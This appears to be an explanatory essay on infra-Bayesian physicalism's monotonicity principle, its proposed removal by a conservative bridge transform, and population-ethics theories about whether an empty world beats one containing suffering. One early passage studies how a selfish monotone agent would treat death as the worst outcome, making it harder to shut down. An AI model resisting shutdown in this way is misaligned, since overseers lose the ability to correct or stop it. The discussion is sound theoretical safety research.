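### Death, duplicates and destroyed worlds

Kosoy and Appel construct a loss for an agent that cares only about its own experiences. They start with a loss for every complete life the agent might have. For each history that the universe actually runs the agent through, they assume the worst possible continuation, and then they take the lowest of the resulting losses.

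Suppose a complete life lasts two days, and that a pleasant day adds 1 to the loss and a painful day adds 4. If the universe runs the agent through one pleasant day and then stops, the construction counts the missing day as painful, so the loss is 1 + 4 = 5. Dying after the first day is therefore as bad as living through the worst possible second day. If there is any chance that the second day will be pleasant, the agent does better by staying alive.

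If the universe runs two versions of the agent, one with two pleasant days and one with two painful days, the loss is 2 because only the best-off version counts. Adding the version with painful days therefore does no harm by this measure. Exact copies don't matter either, since α indicates only whether the universe runs a program, not how many times.

Kosoy and Appel call this construction somewhat arbitrary. An agent could instead add up contributions from different programs, as long as no program's contribution increased the loss. They accept that under any such construction, death must be the worst outcome for a selfish agent and extra copies of it can never be bad for it. They add that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another universe cut off from this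 one can never make things worse, because no world is net-negative for a monotone agent.

### Explaining the conflict with human preferences

Kosoy and Appel grant that preferences that break the principle seem coherent. When a reader asked how the theory could describe people, who arguably have such preferences, Kosoy answered that she didn't know. The post and her reply include several possible explanations.

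The explanation that the post ranks as most plausible is that people aren't physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us physicalists, and it took us centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. Another commenter adds that our ancestors needed to avoid injury so urgently that evolution may have left us with an exaggerated aversion to suffering, which in extreme cases outweighs the wish to exist. Both suggestions might be true, but they explain where a preference came from, and the question is whether a physicalist could have it. The engineer can accept that minds are computations and still want no one to run this particular one. Kosoy also suggests a stranger variant, in which people who thought for long enough would come to believe in a deity or simulator who is a physicalist, and would be right to, but the same difficulty then applies to the deity or simulator.

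The formalism may be wrong, or it may lack an extension that would remove the principle. The post mentions a simple repair, which is to keep only the distributions in which as little computation as possible runs. Kosoy and Appel rejected it at the time because it spoils the results about refinement, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 revision builds on the same idea.

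A third suggestion keeps the principle and changes the agent's beliefs about death. No agent has died before, so none has evidence about what follows death, and an open-minded agent will give some probability to an afterlife. Suppose a monotone agent assigns a loss of 6 to nothingness, 5 to a miserable life and 0 to a pleasant afterlife. If the probability of the afterlife is *q*, death has an expected loss of 6(1 − *q*), which is below 5 when *q* exceeds one sixth. The agent will then choose death over misery, as some people do. But this agent chooses death in the hope of something better, so the suggestion doesn't account for someone who is convinced that death is final and still prefers it, or for the engineer, who prefers the empty universe because it is empty.

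Kosoy's reply also appeals to physics. The expansion of our universe seems to leave only a finite amount of it within reach, which limits how many computations can be run. An agent that values some computations and is indifferent to the rest will therefore avoid the rest, because they use up room. If a computer has space for one life, running R means not running G. This explains much of people's dislike of waste and misery, but in the engineer's empty universe there is no G to run instead, so the agent has no reason to leave the computer idle.

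One suggestion is that hell might not be worse than death because nobody experiences it. If only the best-off future version of a person matters, and we imagine that there is always a dead version, then the person's experience passes to the dead version whenever something worse than death happens to the living one. This is the only explanation that matches the two 5s in the table, where the century of pain counts the same as nothing. But it relies on the rule that only the best-off version matters, which Kosoy and Appel adopted as one convenient way of satisfying the principle. It also implies that a person screaming in pain feels nothing, and the only reason given for believing this is that it would make the theory tidier.

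The remaining option is to accept the result, which the post lists last, as the least plausible. About a year later, Kosoy still considered the clash with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. Anyone who accepts the result has to start the engineer's machine even at odds of a million to one against the good life. A proof that no agent can learn without the principle might justify that, but no such proof exists.

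### Building an AI on the principle

Kosoy and Appel developed the theory as part of their work on making AI safe, so they also asked how much damage the principle would do in practice. They imagine an AI that has learned its user's loss function and acts on a monotone version of it, and they model the real world as a grid of cells like the one in the Game of Life. They argue that in all probable scenarios the outcome would be close to the best one from the user's point of view.

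The argument is stronger than it looks from the table of four worlds, because here the loss is assigned to the history of a whole grid. If the user hates suffering, a history that contains suffering has a higher loss than one that doesn't, so the AI will aim for one without it. The AI can't lower the loss by ignoring the part of the grid where the suffering occurs, because the construction fills in any missing part with the worst that could be there. Suffering inside the user's own world therefore still counts against the AI's plans.

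They identify two exceptions. The AI may choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they think something has probably gone terribly wrong already if those are the only options. It may also choose wrongly if it creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, because the good ones keep its loss from reflecting the bad ones. They see little incentive for it to create such worlds, except perhaps when it has to satisfy several users at once. They expect milder problems from methods that train an AI to imitate people and therefore don't need to learn a loss function. They warn that all of this needs more careful analysis, because they could easily have overlooked other ways to fail.

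The first exception may be more likely than they suggest. Another commenter under *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives the example of a minefield left over from a war. Meteorites falling on it at random would improve it by setting off some of the mines, so the field is worse than a wasteland. Places like this almost never arise by chance, but people make them deliberately when they fight. An AI facing an enemy that threatens to create suffering could have to choose between a ruined world and a worse one, even if it had made no earlier mistake.

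The essay reports the defence that an AI of this kind would create little suffering because the same resources could produce happiness, but strongly opposes relying on it. Kosoy, who evidently wrote the reply, doesn't insist on this defence. Kosoy describes the theory as a direction for research and says that nobody is close to having enough confidence in its philosophical assumptions to build a powerful AI on them.

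## The view that the constraint can be removed

The monotonicity principle comes from one property of the liberal bridge transform: it always allows for the possibility that the universe runs more programs than the agent has found. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which introduces a transform without this property. He credits all of the mathematics to Kosoy, one of the two people who introduced the constraint.

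Most of the theory stays the same, but the agent considers a different set of distributions. It still prepares for the worst one, and its loss still depends only on *y*, the correct table of results, and α, the set of tables that physics leaves open.

### What an agent may believe about running programs

Kosoy and Appel started from beliefs about physics and worked out what those beliefs implied about running programs. Ogren first asks what form any reasonable set of beliefs about running programs must take, however the agent arrived at it. He calls such a set a *computationalist hypothesis*, written *H* here. Its members are distributions over pairs (*y*, α), including incomplete ones, whose probabilities add up to less than 1. *H* must meet two conditions.

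The first is that the correct table always belongs to α:

supp *H* ⊆ elΓ, where elΓ = {(*y*, α) : *y* ∈ α}

Here supp *H* is the set of pairs to which some distribution in *H* gives nonzero probability. With three tables, the condition rules out the pair (3, {1, 2}), in which table 3 is correct although physics has excluded it.

The second condition resembles the second test in the liberal transform. Take any rule *s* that replaces tables with other tables, apply it to *y* while leaving α alone, and throw away the pairs whose new table lies outside α. What remains must already belong to *H*:

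χ(*s* × id)∗*H* ⊆ *H* for every *s* : Γ → Γ

The asterisk means that each pair's probability moves with it, and χ does the throwing away.

Suppose *H* contains a distribution that is certain of (1, {1, 2, 3}), meaning that table 1 is correct but the physics is compatible with all three tables. Replacing 1 with 2 gives (2, {1, 2, 3}), which is allowed because 2 is in α. *H* must therefore also contain a distribution that is certain of (2, {1, 2, 3}) and, by the same reasoning, one that is certain of (3, {1, 2, 3}), so the agent can't be sure which table is correct. If *H* instead contains a distribution that is certain of (1, {1}), replacing 1 with 2 gives no allowed pair, because 2 is not in {1}, and *H* need not contain any alternative. An agent can therefore be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 only if something in its world computes the product.

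This is compatible with the engineer being sure that R is a life of pain before anyone has run it, because an agent can know part of a result without knowing all of it. Suppose R's full result is a detailed record of the century. General knowledge about injuries may be enough to show that the record is painful, so α contains no table with a pleasant record, but it still contains a great many tables with different painful ones. Since those tables give different results for R, the engineer's world does not run R. Ogren makes the same point with a man who can tell that he would dislike a kiss in a thunderstorm, although nobody has simulated his brain in detail.

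The second condition also links programs to one another. Suppose a small program P outputs 0 or 1, and a universe runs R exactly when P outputs 1. If that universe ran R without running P, α would contain some tables with 0 for P and others with 1, and the agent could replace a table that has 1 with one that has 0 without changing α. Since α determines whether the universe runs R, it would still run R after the replacement, even though P now outputs 0. This contradicts the setup, so if the universe runs R, it must also run P. Similarly, if the agent is certain that two programs, such as 7 × 9 and 9 × 7, have the same result, a world that runs one of them runs the other.

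Hypotheses in the 2021 theory satisfy both conditions, but they also have to include everything the liberal transform allows, in particular the possibility that every program is running. Ogren's definition drops that extra requirement. *H* can contain only distributions that the liberal transform allows, but it doesn't have to contain all of them.

### The conservative bridge transform

The agent still needs a way to get from beliefs about physics to a computationalist hypothesis. The conservative bridge transform starts with the liberal one, which gives a set of distributions over triples of a correct table, a set α and a physical history *x*, and then takes four more steps.

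1. Keep only the *maximal* distributions. A distribution is maximal if moving some of its probability to a larger α, or adding probability to it, would always take it out of the set. A larger α means less computation, so these are the distributions in which the universe computes as little as the hypothesis permits.
2. Apply every replacement rule *s* to every maximal distribution, throw away the triples whose new table lies outside α, and add whatever remains. Without this step, the result might fail the second condition.
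3. Add all weighted averages of the distributions collected so far, and all limits of such averages. Mathematicians call the result the closed convex hull.
4. Add every smaller incomplete distribution.

Ogren calls the ordering in the first step the *information order*. The fourth step is also a kind of downward closure, but it only lowers probabilities. The downward closure that caused the problem in 2021 moved probability to smaller sets α and therefore toward more computation.

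For example, the faulty lamp glows green with probability 0.9 if its program returns 0 and 0.3 if it returns 1. Under the liberal transform, the probability that this world runs the program could be anything from 0.6 to 1.

Take the case where the correct result is 0. The maximal distribution is this one:

| α | Lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {0}, program running | green | 0.6 |
| {0, 1}, program not running | green | 0.3 |
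| {0, 1}, program not running | red | 0.1 |

Moving more of the green probability to {0, 1} would break the liberal transform's second test, because replacing 0 with 1 would then give green a probability above 0.3. In the second step, the same replacement removes the first row and leaves a distribution with a total probability of 0.4. This distribution is incomplete, so it wasn't among the maximal distributions, and the second step puts it back. If the correct result is 1, the last two rows stay the same and the remaining 0.6 goes to a running program and a red lamp. Averaging the two cases doesn't change the 0.6, and neither does adding incomplete distributions.

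So in every complete distribution, the world runs the program with probability exactly 0.6. If someone unplugs the lamp, its colour no longer depends on the program, and the probability is exactly 0. The agent can now be certain that its world does not run a program. Kosoy informally describes the rule as the assumption that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

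### What the agent can now prefer

The engineer's empty universe has the same history whatever R and G would output. Its largest possible α therefore contains all four tables, and the conservative transform keeps only that α. The loss is 0, as the designer specified. In the second universe, the history depends on R's result, which restricts α to two tables, and the loss is 5. The agent therefore prefers the empty universe by five units, whereas the 2021 agent was indifferent.

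The other two worlds also keep their original losses. (The missing probability in an incomplete distribution counts as zero loss, so the losses must never be negative. Adding 3 to all four ensures this without changing any choice here.) The engineer's machine is again worth starting only when the chance of the good life is above 62.5%.

The agent can also treat hidden suffering as unlikely. In both versions of the theory, it may assign probabilities to whole hypotheses. Suppose it gives 99% to a hypothesis on which nothing in a distant galaxy runs R, and 1% to one on which a computer buried there does. In 2021 this was no help, because the first hypothesis also left open that R was running, and the worst expected loss was 5 regardless. With the conservative transform it is

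0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

The agent still worries about the buried computer, but in proportion to how likely it thinks the computer is.

The designer of a selfish agent also gains some freedom. In the two-day example, where a pleasant day adds 1 to the loss and a painful one adds 4, the designer no longer has to count a missing day as painful. If a missing day adds 2, the agent will prefer death to a painful second day. If the universe runs one version of the agent through two pleasant days and another through two painful ones, the designer is no longer limited to the better-off version's loss of 2 and may use the average, 5, or the worse-off version's 8. Ogren mentions this wider choice for multiple versions as one of the benefits of the revision.

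The revision does not require the agent to prefer the empty universe. A designer who thinks that any life is better than none can still write a monotone loss function, and the agent will act on it. Under the revision, the loss function determines which universe the agent prefers, as it does in standard decision theory.

### What the new transform is proved to do

Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis. He also proves that the transform is *idempotent*, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing.

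If we treat α in a computationalist hypothesis *H* as the physical history, the agent works out a second α from it, as it would from any other history. The second α can't contain a table that the first excludes, because replacing the correct table with that one would produce a pair that the first condition forbids. It can be as large as the first, because the second condition guarantees that the resulting distribution passes the liberal transform's tests. Keeping only maximal distributions therefore makes the two sets equal, and the agent ends up with *H* again.

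The conservative transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis from some set of beliefs about tables and histories. These include hypotheses in which particular programs are not running, which the liberal transform cannot produce. So an agent that uses the conservative transform can still hold any belief that the two conditions allow.

The distributions that several computationalist hypotheses have in common form another computationalist hypothesis, and so does a weighted average of finitely many such hypotheses. The calculation with the buried computer relied on the result about averages. Ogren counts these results as weak evidence that the definition is natural. "Weak" seems right, because although a definition that fails such simple tests is rarely worth keeping, many definitions pass them without describing anything important.

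### What the agent gives up

Kosoy and Appel objected in 2021 that keeping only the maximal distributions would spoil refinement and probably learning too. An example in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that they were right about refinement.

Suppose there is one program, which returns 1 or 2, so that Γ = {1, 2}, and only one possible physical history. At first the agent knows nothing about the result. The history is the same for either result, so the largest α is {1, 2}, and the conservative transform implies that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then learns that the result is 1, α can no longer be {1, 2}, because replacing 1 with 2 would produce a result that the agent has ruled out. Only α = {1} remains, and the transform now implies that the world does run the program.

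The second hypothesis is strictly more informative than the first, since it rules out one of the two results and adds no others. Yet the agent has gone from being sure that the program isn't running to being sure that it is. The liberal transform avoids this reversal, because under it the agent already allowed for the program running before it knew the result.

As an illustration, give the agent a loss of 5 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. (These figures are not Ogren's.)

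| What the agent knows | Worst expected loss, liberal | Worst expected loss, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| The result is 1 | 5 | 5 |

An infra-Bayesian agent's worst expected loss is supposed to guarantee that, if the hypothesis is right, the agent will do no worse than this on average. Ruling out possibilities should never raise this loss, because the worst member of a subset is at most as bad as the worst member of the full set. Here better information raises it from 0 to 5, so the 0 was not a reliable guarantee.

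One could defend the transform by arguing that something presumably computed the result for the agent to learn that it was 1, so the program was running and the agent has simply discovered this. But then the agent was wrong to be certain beforehand that the program was not running. Ogren describes the original hypothesis, in which the agent knows nothing, as implying "absolutely no connection between computations and physics", which is a strong conclusion to draw from total ignorance.

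Finer descriptions cause the same problem. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes that the room with the sealed metal box doesn't run the multiplication, and it has to retract this conclusion when it finds the circuit inside. If the box runs R instead, the agent first assigns the room a loss of 0 and later a loss of 5, even though nothing in the room has changed.

The two transforms therefore err in opposite directions. A liberal agent can never rule out a tortured mind in the box, so it sees no gain in leaving R off. A conservative agent with only the coarse description is certain that there's no such mind. The second error seems more tolerable, because the agent can correct for it by giving some probability to hypotheses in which the box contains something. But the agent has to think of those hypotheses and weigh them sensibly itself, because the transform doesn't reveal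 what the agent's description leaves out.

### The missing learning theory

Whether losing refinement matters depends on how it affects learning, and the theory is incomplete on this point. The usual way to show that an agent learns is to prove a *regret bound*. An agent's regret is the difference between the loss it incurs and the loss it would have incurred had it known from the start which hypothesis was true. A regret bound shows that this difference stays small, or shrinks as the agent gains experience.

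Refinement might help with such a proof because the agent's guarantee should improve as evidence rules out possibilities, until it matches what a fully informed agent could achieve. Under the conservative transform, the guarantee can jump upwards instead. That doesn't show that learning fails, since the proof might take another route or exclude the troublesome cases. Kosoy and Appel said only that they expected a problem, and Ogren doesn't show that they were wrong. He calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the theory now that the monotonicity problem is resolved. Nobody seems to have proved a regret bound for physicalist agents with either transform.

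Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly right about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not. Under the revised theory, a hypothesis can imply that nothing in a galaxy suffers, and the agent can start out believing it. But no search of the galaxy would confirm it, so an agent that prefers empty worlds may never find out whether it is in one, and a regret bound would have to allow for that.

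She has also sketched a possible definition of learning. She argues that an agent can't, in general, learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. But given enough computing power, it can learn about computable mathematics and then use what it has learned to plan. Her agent consists of a *Simulator* that runs computations, a *Learner* that chooses them and studies the results, and a *Controller* that interacts with the outside world using a program the Learner has written. The agent has learned successfully if its average regret over the training period approaches zero as that period grows.

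This definition doesn't require a monotone loss, so it would cover an agent that ranks the R world below the empty one. But it requires the agent to ignore the side effects of its own experiments, including any harm to minds inside the simulations, because unlimited experimentation is usually impossible otherwise. This requirement is awkward for an agent whose purpose might be to avoid running R. The sketch also gives a goal but no algorithm for reaching it.

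Another approach, which Ogren suggests, is to list the properties that a bridge transform ought to have and prove that only one transform has them all. The choice between the liberal and conservative versions would then depend on the list. The candidates would presumably include refinement and the ability to conclude that a program isn't running. These two conflict, so someone would still have to decide which to give up.

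### Transcartesian agents

Kosoy has proposed a different solution, which doesn't change the bridge transform. It builds on the suggestion that people violate the monotonicity principle because they aren't physicalists. If so, an AI that assumes its user is a physicalist will get the wrong answer when it tries to work out what the user wants.

She therefore describes a *transcartesian* AI, which regards itself as an ordinary part of the universe but gives its user a special place. Each of its hypotheses comes with an extra rule that takes a complete physical history and extracts the sequence of things the user saw and did. The user's actions in that sequence must be the ones the user's program would produce. The AI's loss can then depend directly on the sequence and doesn't have to be monotone. Since the sequence may be short, the AI can respect the preference of a user who would rather die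 than live in misery.

Removing the constraint in this way means that bridge rules are needed again, this time to locate the user. An AI that favours short hypotheses may come to believe that the user lives in a simulation merely because the user is easier to find there. Kosoy doesn't consider this a danger in itself, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling for the same reason. This argument is more reassuring about whether the AI and the user will agree than about whether they will be right.

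The proposal doesn't obviously help the engineer. The engineer never sees the second universe once it exists, so the sequence of sights and actions contains at most the press of a button. A loss that depends only on this sequence can count the press as bad, but it wouldn't count the same century of pain as bad if the pain started by accident. Kosoy allows a hybrid loss that also depends on which computations the universe runs, but the loss must still be monotone in those computations, so running R can't count as worse than running nothing. She adds that the idea extends to users whose rewards depend on things they don't observe. That might cover a wish for a distant universe to stay empty, but she hasn't worked out the details.

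## What population ethics says about an empty world

Without the constraint, whoever writes the loss function decides where the empty world ranks. Population ethicists have studied a similar decision for decades, comparing outcomes that differ in how many people live and who those people are. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) reviews their main theories to assess whether human extinction would be bad. He leaves aside Schopenhauer's remark that it would have been better if the sun had produced as little life on earth as on the moon, but his formulas also cover a world without life.

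So far, −5 and +3 have measured how much the choosing agent likes a world. From now on they are *welfare levels*, which measure how good a life is for the person who lives it, so R is a life at −5 whatever the engineer thinks of it. Zero on this scale separates lives worth living from those that aren't, so it isn't a mere convention. Although adding ten to all of an agent's utilities changed nothing, adding ten to R's welfare would turn a century of pain into a rather good life.

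### Adding up the lives

The simplest theory, total utilitarianism, is what Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls "one easy answer". It values a world by the sum of the welfare in it:

V = Σ *uᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the lifetime welfare of person *i*. The sum over nobody is 0, so we don't have to stipulate a value of 0 for the empty world. G gets 3, the world with both lives gets −2 and R gets −5. These match the utilities in the original table, so a total utilitarian engineer will start the machine under the same conditions as that agent.

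On this view, enough good lives can always make up for R. With two lives like G alongside R, the total is +1 and the empty world is worse. The same arithmetic leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A total utilitarian has to prefer eleven million people at +0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, to a thousand people at +100, because the first total is 110,000 and the second is 100,000.

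One way out is to measure welfare with two numbers instead of one. In the version that Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, the first number measures something like John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures and the second measures the lower ones. Each number is still summed across all the lives in a world, but the second total matters only when the first totals tie. Suppose G is (1, 2) and R, a life of bodily pain, is (0, −5). A world with one G and a million lives like R has a total of (1, −4,999,998), which ranks above the empty world's (0, 0). Mogensen considers a milder case, suggesting that the best human lives might outweigh any number of broiler chickens if the chickens' lives fall only just below zero. The result is hard to believe when R is a century of agony, but a lexical total utilitarian can avoid it by giving R a negative first number too.

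In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an opposing argument from principles that most people find plausible. It concludes that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. One of its two key premises denies that enough lives just below zero would be worse than any given number of terrible ones, a claim that mirrors the repugnant conclusion. If a century of severe pain is deep enough, the empty world is better than every world that contains R, however many lives like G we add.

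### Raising the bar for a life worth adding

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before they add:

V = Σ (*uᵢ* − *c*)

A new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. When *c* is 0, this is total utilitarianism. With a critical level of 1, G scores 2, the empty world 0, the world with both lives −4 and R −6, which is the same order as under total utilitarianism. With a critical level of 4, G scores −1 and the empty world ranks first.

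That is a surprising claim about a life that is good for the person living it. The theory's defenders accept it for two reasons. A positive critical level blocks the repugnant conclusion, because each of those eleven million lives at +0.01 now counts against its world. It also favours long lives over short ones. One life at 10 and two lives at 5 have the same total, but with a critical level of 4, the long life is worth 6 and the two short ones are worth 2 together. John Broome defends a positive level and gives longevity as a reason.

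The problem appears when the engineer has to choose between creating ten lives like G and creating the single life R. At a critical level of 4, the ten good lives have a value of −10 and the century of pain has a value of −9, so the engineer ought to choose the pain. Thornley argues that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and "sadistic" conclusions, and this is a sadistic one. Lowering *c* to 1 gives the ten good lives positive value, but enough lives at +0.5 would still count as worse than R.

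Critical levels are harder to defend once animals are counted. Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most animals, even if their lives are worth living, fall below any critical level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion. The world would then be better without them. Blackorby and colleagues, who defend critical levels, would lower the level for species whose members have little sense of their own past and future, and set it at zero for those that live only in the present. But a large enough population of barely contented ants would then be better than any number of flourishing people, which brings back the repugnant conclusion.

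A different response is to doubt that there is a single critical level. On critical-range views, adding a life above some range of welfare improves the world, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Adding a life inside the range makes the new world *incommensurable* with the old one, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga trace this sort of incomparability to the difficulties of deciding what makes a life valuable and comparing the welfare of different people.

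One way to apply the idea is to run the critical-level formula for every *c* in the range and rank two worlds only if every *c* gives the same order. With a range from 1 to 4, the value of G falls from 2 to −1 as *c* rises, so G and the empty world, whose value is always 0, are incomparable. The value of R falls from −6 to −9 and that of the world with both lives from −4 to −10, so the empty world is better than either.

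If we add more good lives, so that the world contains R and four lives like G, its value is 2 when *c* is 1 and −13 when *c* is 4. The empty world is then no longer better. Oddly, the four good lives have stopped the century of pain from counting as a reason to prefer the empty world, even though nobody has claimed that they outweigh the pain. An engineer who holds this view also violates completeness, but that is easier to accept than this result.

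### Averages, and the average of nobody

Average utilitarians divide the total by the number of people, *N*:

V = Σ *uᵢ* / *N*

The average is 3 for G, −1 for the world with both lives and −5 for R. For the empty world, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. We could assign it a value of 0, but the definition of an average doesn't justify that choice.

Variable-value theories multiply the average by a function of *N* that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. They can assign a value to the empty world, but only with a function chosen to remove the division by zero. If the function is *N*/(*N* + 1), for example, the *N* cancels and the value is Σ *uᵢ* / (*N* + 1), which gives 0 for the empty world, 1.5 for G, about −0.67 for both lives and −2.5 for R.

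The engineer could also include people who already exist elsewhere in the average. Suppose a million of them live at +6. Leaving the second universe empty keeps the average at 6, while either R or G lowers it, so the average utilitarian prefers the empty universe even to the good life. If the million live at −10 instead, R raises the average. Under average utilitarianism, the engineer ought then to run a century of pain rather than leave the second universe empty, because everyone else is worse off. The misery of strangers in another universe doesn't seem to be a good reason to do that.

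### Counting only the suffering

Karl Popper proposed minimising avoidable suffering for all instead of maximising happiness. Taken as a theory of value, this is negative utilitarianism, which values a world by its suffering alone. To apply it to the four worlds, we need to know what the two lives contain as well as their net welfare. Let R contain five units of suffering and no happiness, and G three units of happiness and no suffering.

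| Theory | G | Empty | R and G | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Critical level of 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Critical level of 4 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −9 |
| Average | 3 | no value | −1 | −5 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The empty world ties with G, and both rank above the other two. The tie holds only if G contains no suffering. If G contains four units of happiness and one of suffering, its welfare is still +3 but its value is −1, and the empty world alone comes first. A negative utilitarian can also use happiness to break ties. If G contains no suffering, this gives the same order as total utilitarianism, but any suffering in G still puts the empty world first.

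Few philosophers today accept negative utilitarianism. Many more accept a weaker claim, the *procreation asymmetry*, which says that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, R is worse than the empty world, and G is neither better nor worse than it.

Broome showed that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, the empty world would be as good as G, and also as good as a world in which the same person lives at +4 instead of +3. G and the +4 world would then be equally good, although the +4 world is better for the only person there. So when a neutral life is added, the new world must be incomparable with the old one, as it is when the added life falls inside a critical range.

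This implies that a neutral change can cancel out a bad one. In one world, Afryea lives alone at welfare level 5. In a second, she lives at 5 and Beom-seok lives at 1. In a third, they both live at 4. The third world is better than the second, since the same people have more total welfare and share it equally. The second is not worse than the first, since it only adds a life worth living. So the third is not worse than the first, even though Afryea is worse off and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels out bad things, and he takes it as a reason to give up the asymmetry. Others keep the asymmetry and give up the *decomposition principle*, which says that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad overall.

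Mogensen uses this result against the common charge that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. The argument behind the charge is that some of the billions of people yet to be born will be miserable and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing, so it would be better if none of them came to exist. That conclusion requires the decomposition principle, without which a population of good and bad lives need not be worse than an empty world.

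The defence is weak for R and G because it depends on finding a world with the same two people, both with lives worth living, that is no better than the mixed one. R and G have a total of −2, so an equal split would leave each at −1. If G were at 11 instead of 3, someone could reasonably prefer the mixed world to one in which both people live at 1, and the asymmetry would then no longer rank the empty world above the mixed one. The agent's ranking of the empty world therefore depends on how good G is, even on a theory that gives the goodness of G no weight of its own.

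### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. His book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) made the argument famous, and Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a reply to critics from 2012, restates its core as four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. It is good for pain to be absent, even when nobody exists to enjoy this.
4. It is not bad for pleasure to be absent, unless somebody is deprived of it.

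He means claims 3 and 4 as comparisons: the absence of pain is better than its presence, and the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence as long as the person who would have felt the pleasure never exists.

Benatar considers the asymmetry a fundamental moral truth, and he argues that it best explains several things most people believe. They think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones, and that it is odd to have a child for that child's own sake. They are rightly sad about distant people who suffer, but they don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited planets. Benatar adds that we can regret, for a child's sake, having brought it into a life of suffering, but when a happy child never exists, there is nobody for whose sake we can regret it.

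The empty world has an advantage over the version of G with four units of pleasure and one of pain, because it lacks the pain, while G has no advantage over the empty world, because the missing pleasure deprives nobody. So never existing is better for this person, and since every actual life includes some pain, the same goes for everyone. Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, "and indeed no more conscious life". The argument doesn't apply to a painless G, since Benatar says, as his critic Brown points out, that we should be indifferent between a life with no bad in it and never existing.

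An obvious objection is that the argument ignores how much pleasure and pain a life contains. Thaddeus Metz, another critic, thinks we need to know both amounts before we can call a life a harm. Otherwise, a hundred blissful years with one pinprick would count as a misfortune. Benatar replies that Metz misunderstands the comparison. If the empty world has an advantage over existence, and existence has none over the empty world because its pleasures don't count as one, then existence is worse however large those pleasures are.

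The reply is consistent, but it again relies on the decomposition principle, this time within a single life, and Mogensen gives an example against it. Csaba could have two periods of mild pleasure, at levels 1 and 1. His life would contain no pain, so by Benatar's own account it would be no worse for him than never existing. Or he could have great bliss followed by mild suffering, at levels 5 and −1. Most people would say the second life is better for him. If so, it can't be worse than never existing, despite the pain in it. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that any pain is ever worth undergoing for a greater pleasure later, which is hard to accept.

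Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, grants Benatar even more and still rejects his conclusion. Draper agrees that the pain in a happy life is a reason to prefer that the person never exist, and that the pleasure is no reason to prefer that they exist. But Draper argues that the first reason is undercut by the fact that the pleasure amply compensates for the pain. Existence and non-existence are then incomparable for that person, and neither is better.

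Draper also points out that Benatar compares existing with never existing only for the person concerned, and explicitly not for the world. Even if every life harmed the person who lived it, the argument for a world without consciousness would still need a premise linking what is worse for each person to what is worse overall. Draper thinks that impersonal reasons favour the world with the happy life.

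Nothing compensates for R's pain, so the engineer can reject every step of Benatar's argument and still prefer the empty universe.

### Better for whom?

A more basic worry about that preference is that it is unclear whom the empty world is better for. If the engineer leaves the machine off, the person who would have lived R never exists.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, call the general version of this the existential question, which is whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Broome, Parfit and Krister Bykvist doubted that it could. Their argument, applied to R, starts by supposing that existing is worse for her than not existing. Then not existing is better for her, so if she had never existed, that would have been better for her. But nothing can be better or worse for somebody who never exists, so the supposition must be false.

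Arrhenius and Rabinowicz deny that if not existing is better for her, it would also have been better for her had she never existed. "Better for" relates a person and two states of affairs. She exists in the world that runs R, so it can be true in that world that not existing is better for her. In the empty world she doesn't exist, so the relation doesn't hold and nothing is better for her.

*Better to be than not to be?* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2012) uses the fitting-attitudes analysis of value to explain what could make this true. The analysis explains what is good in terms of what it would be fitting to favour. Roughly, one state is better for a person than another if someone who cared about her for her own sake ought to prefer it. A friend of the woman living R could sensibly wish, for her sake, that she had never been born, even though she would then never have existed to benefit.

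Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) go further in *On the social and personal value of existence*, arguing that never existing is worse for a person who would have had a good life. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, criticize the metaphysical argument against such comparisons, which starts from the fact that merely possible people don't exist. They object that this argument would also imply that no world is better than any other for any person, even when that person exists in both.

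Even if Broome is right, his claim threatens the engineer's preference only in combination with the *person-affecting restriction*. *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction* (Arrhenius, 2015) describes this restriction as the view that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Together, Broome's claim and the restriction imply that the empty world is not better than R, because it isn't better for anybody. That result makes the restriction look like the weaker of the two premises, even though it sounds reasonable at first.

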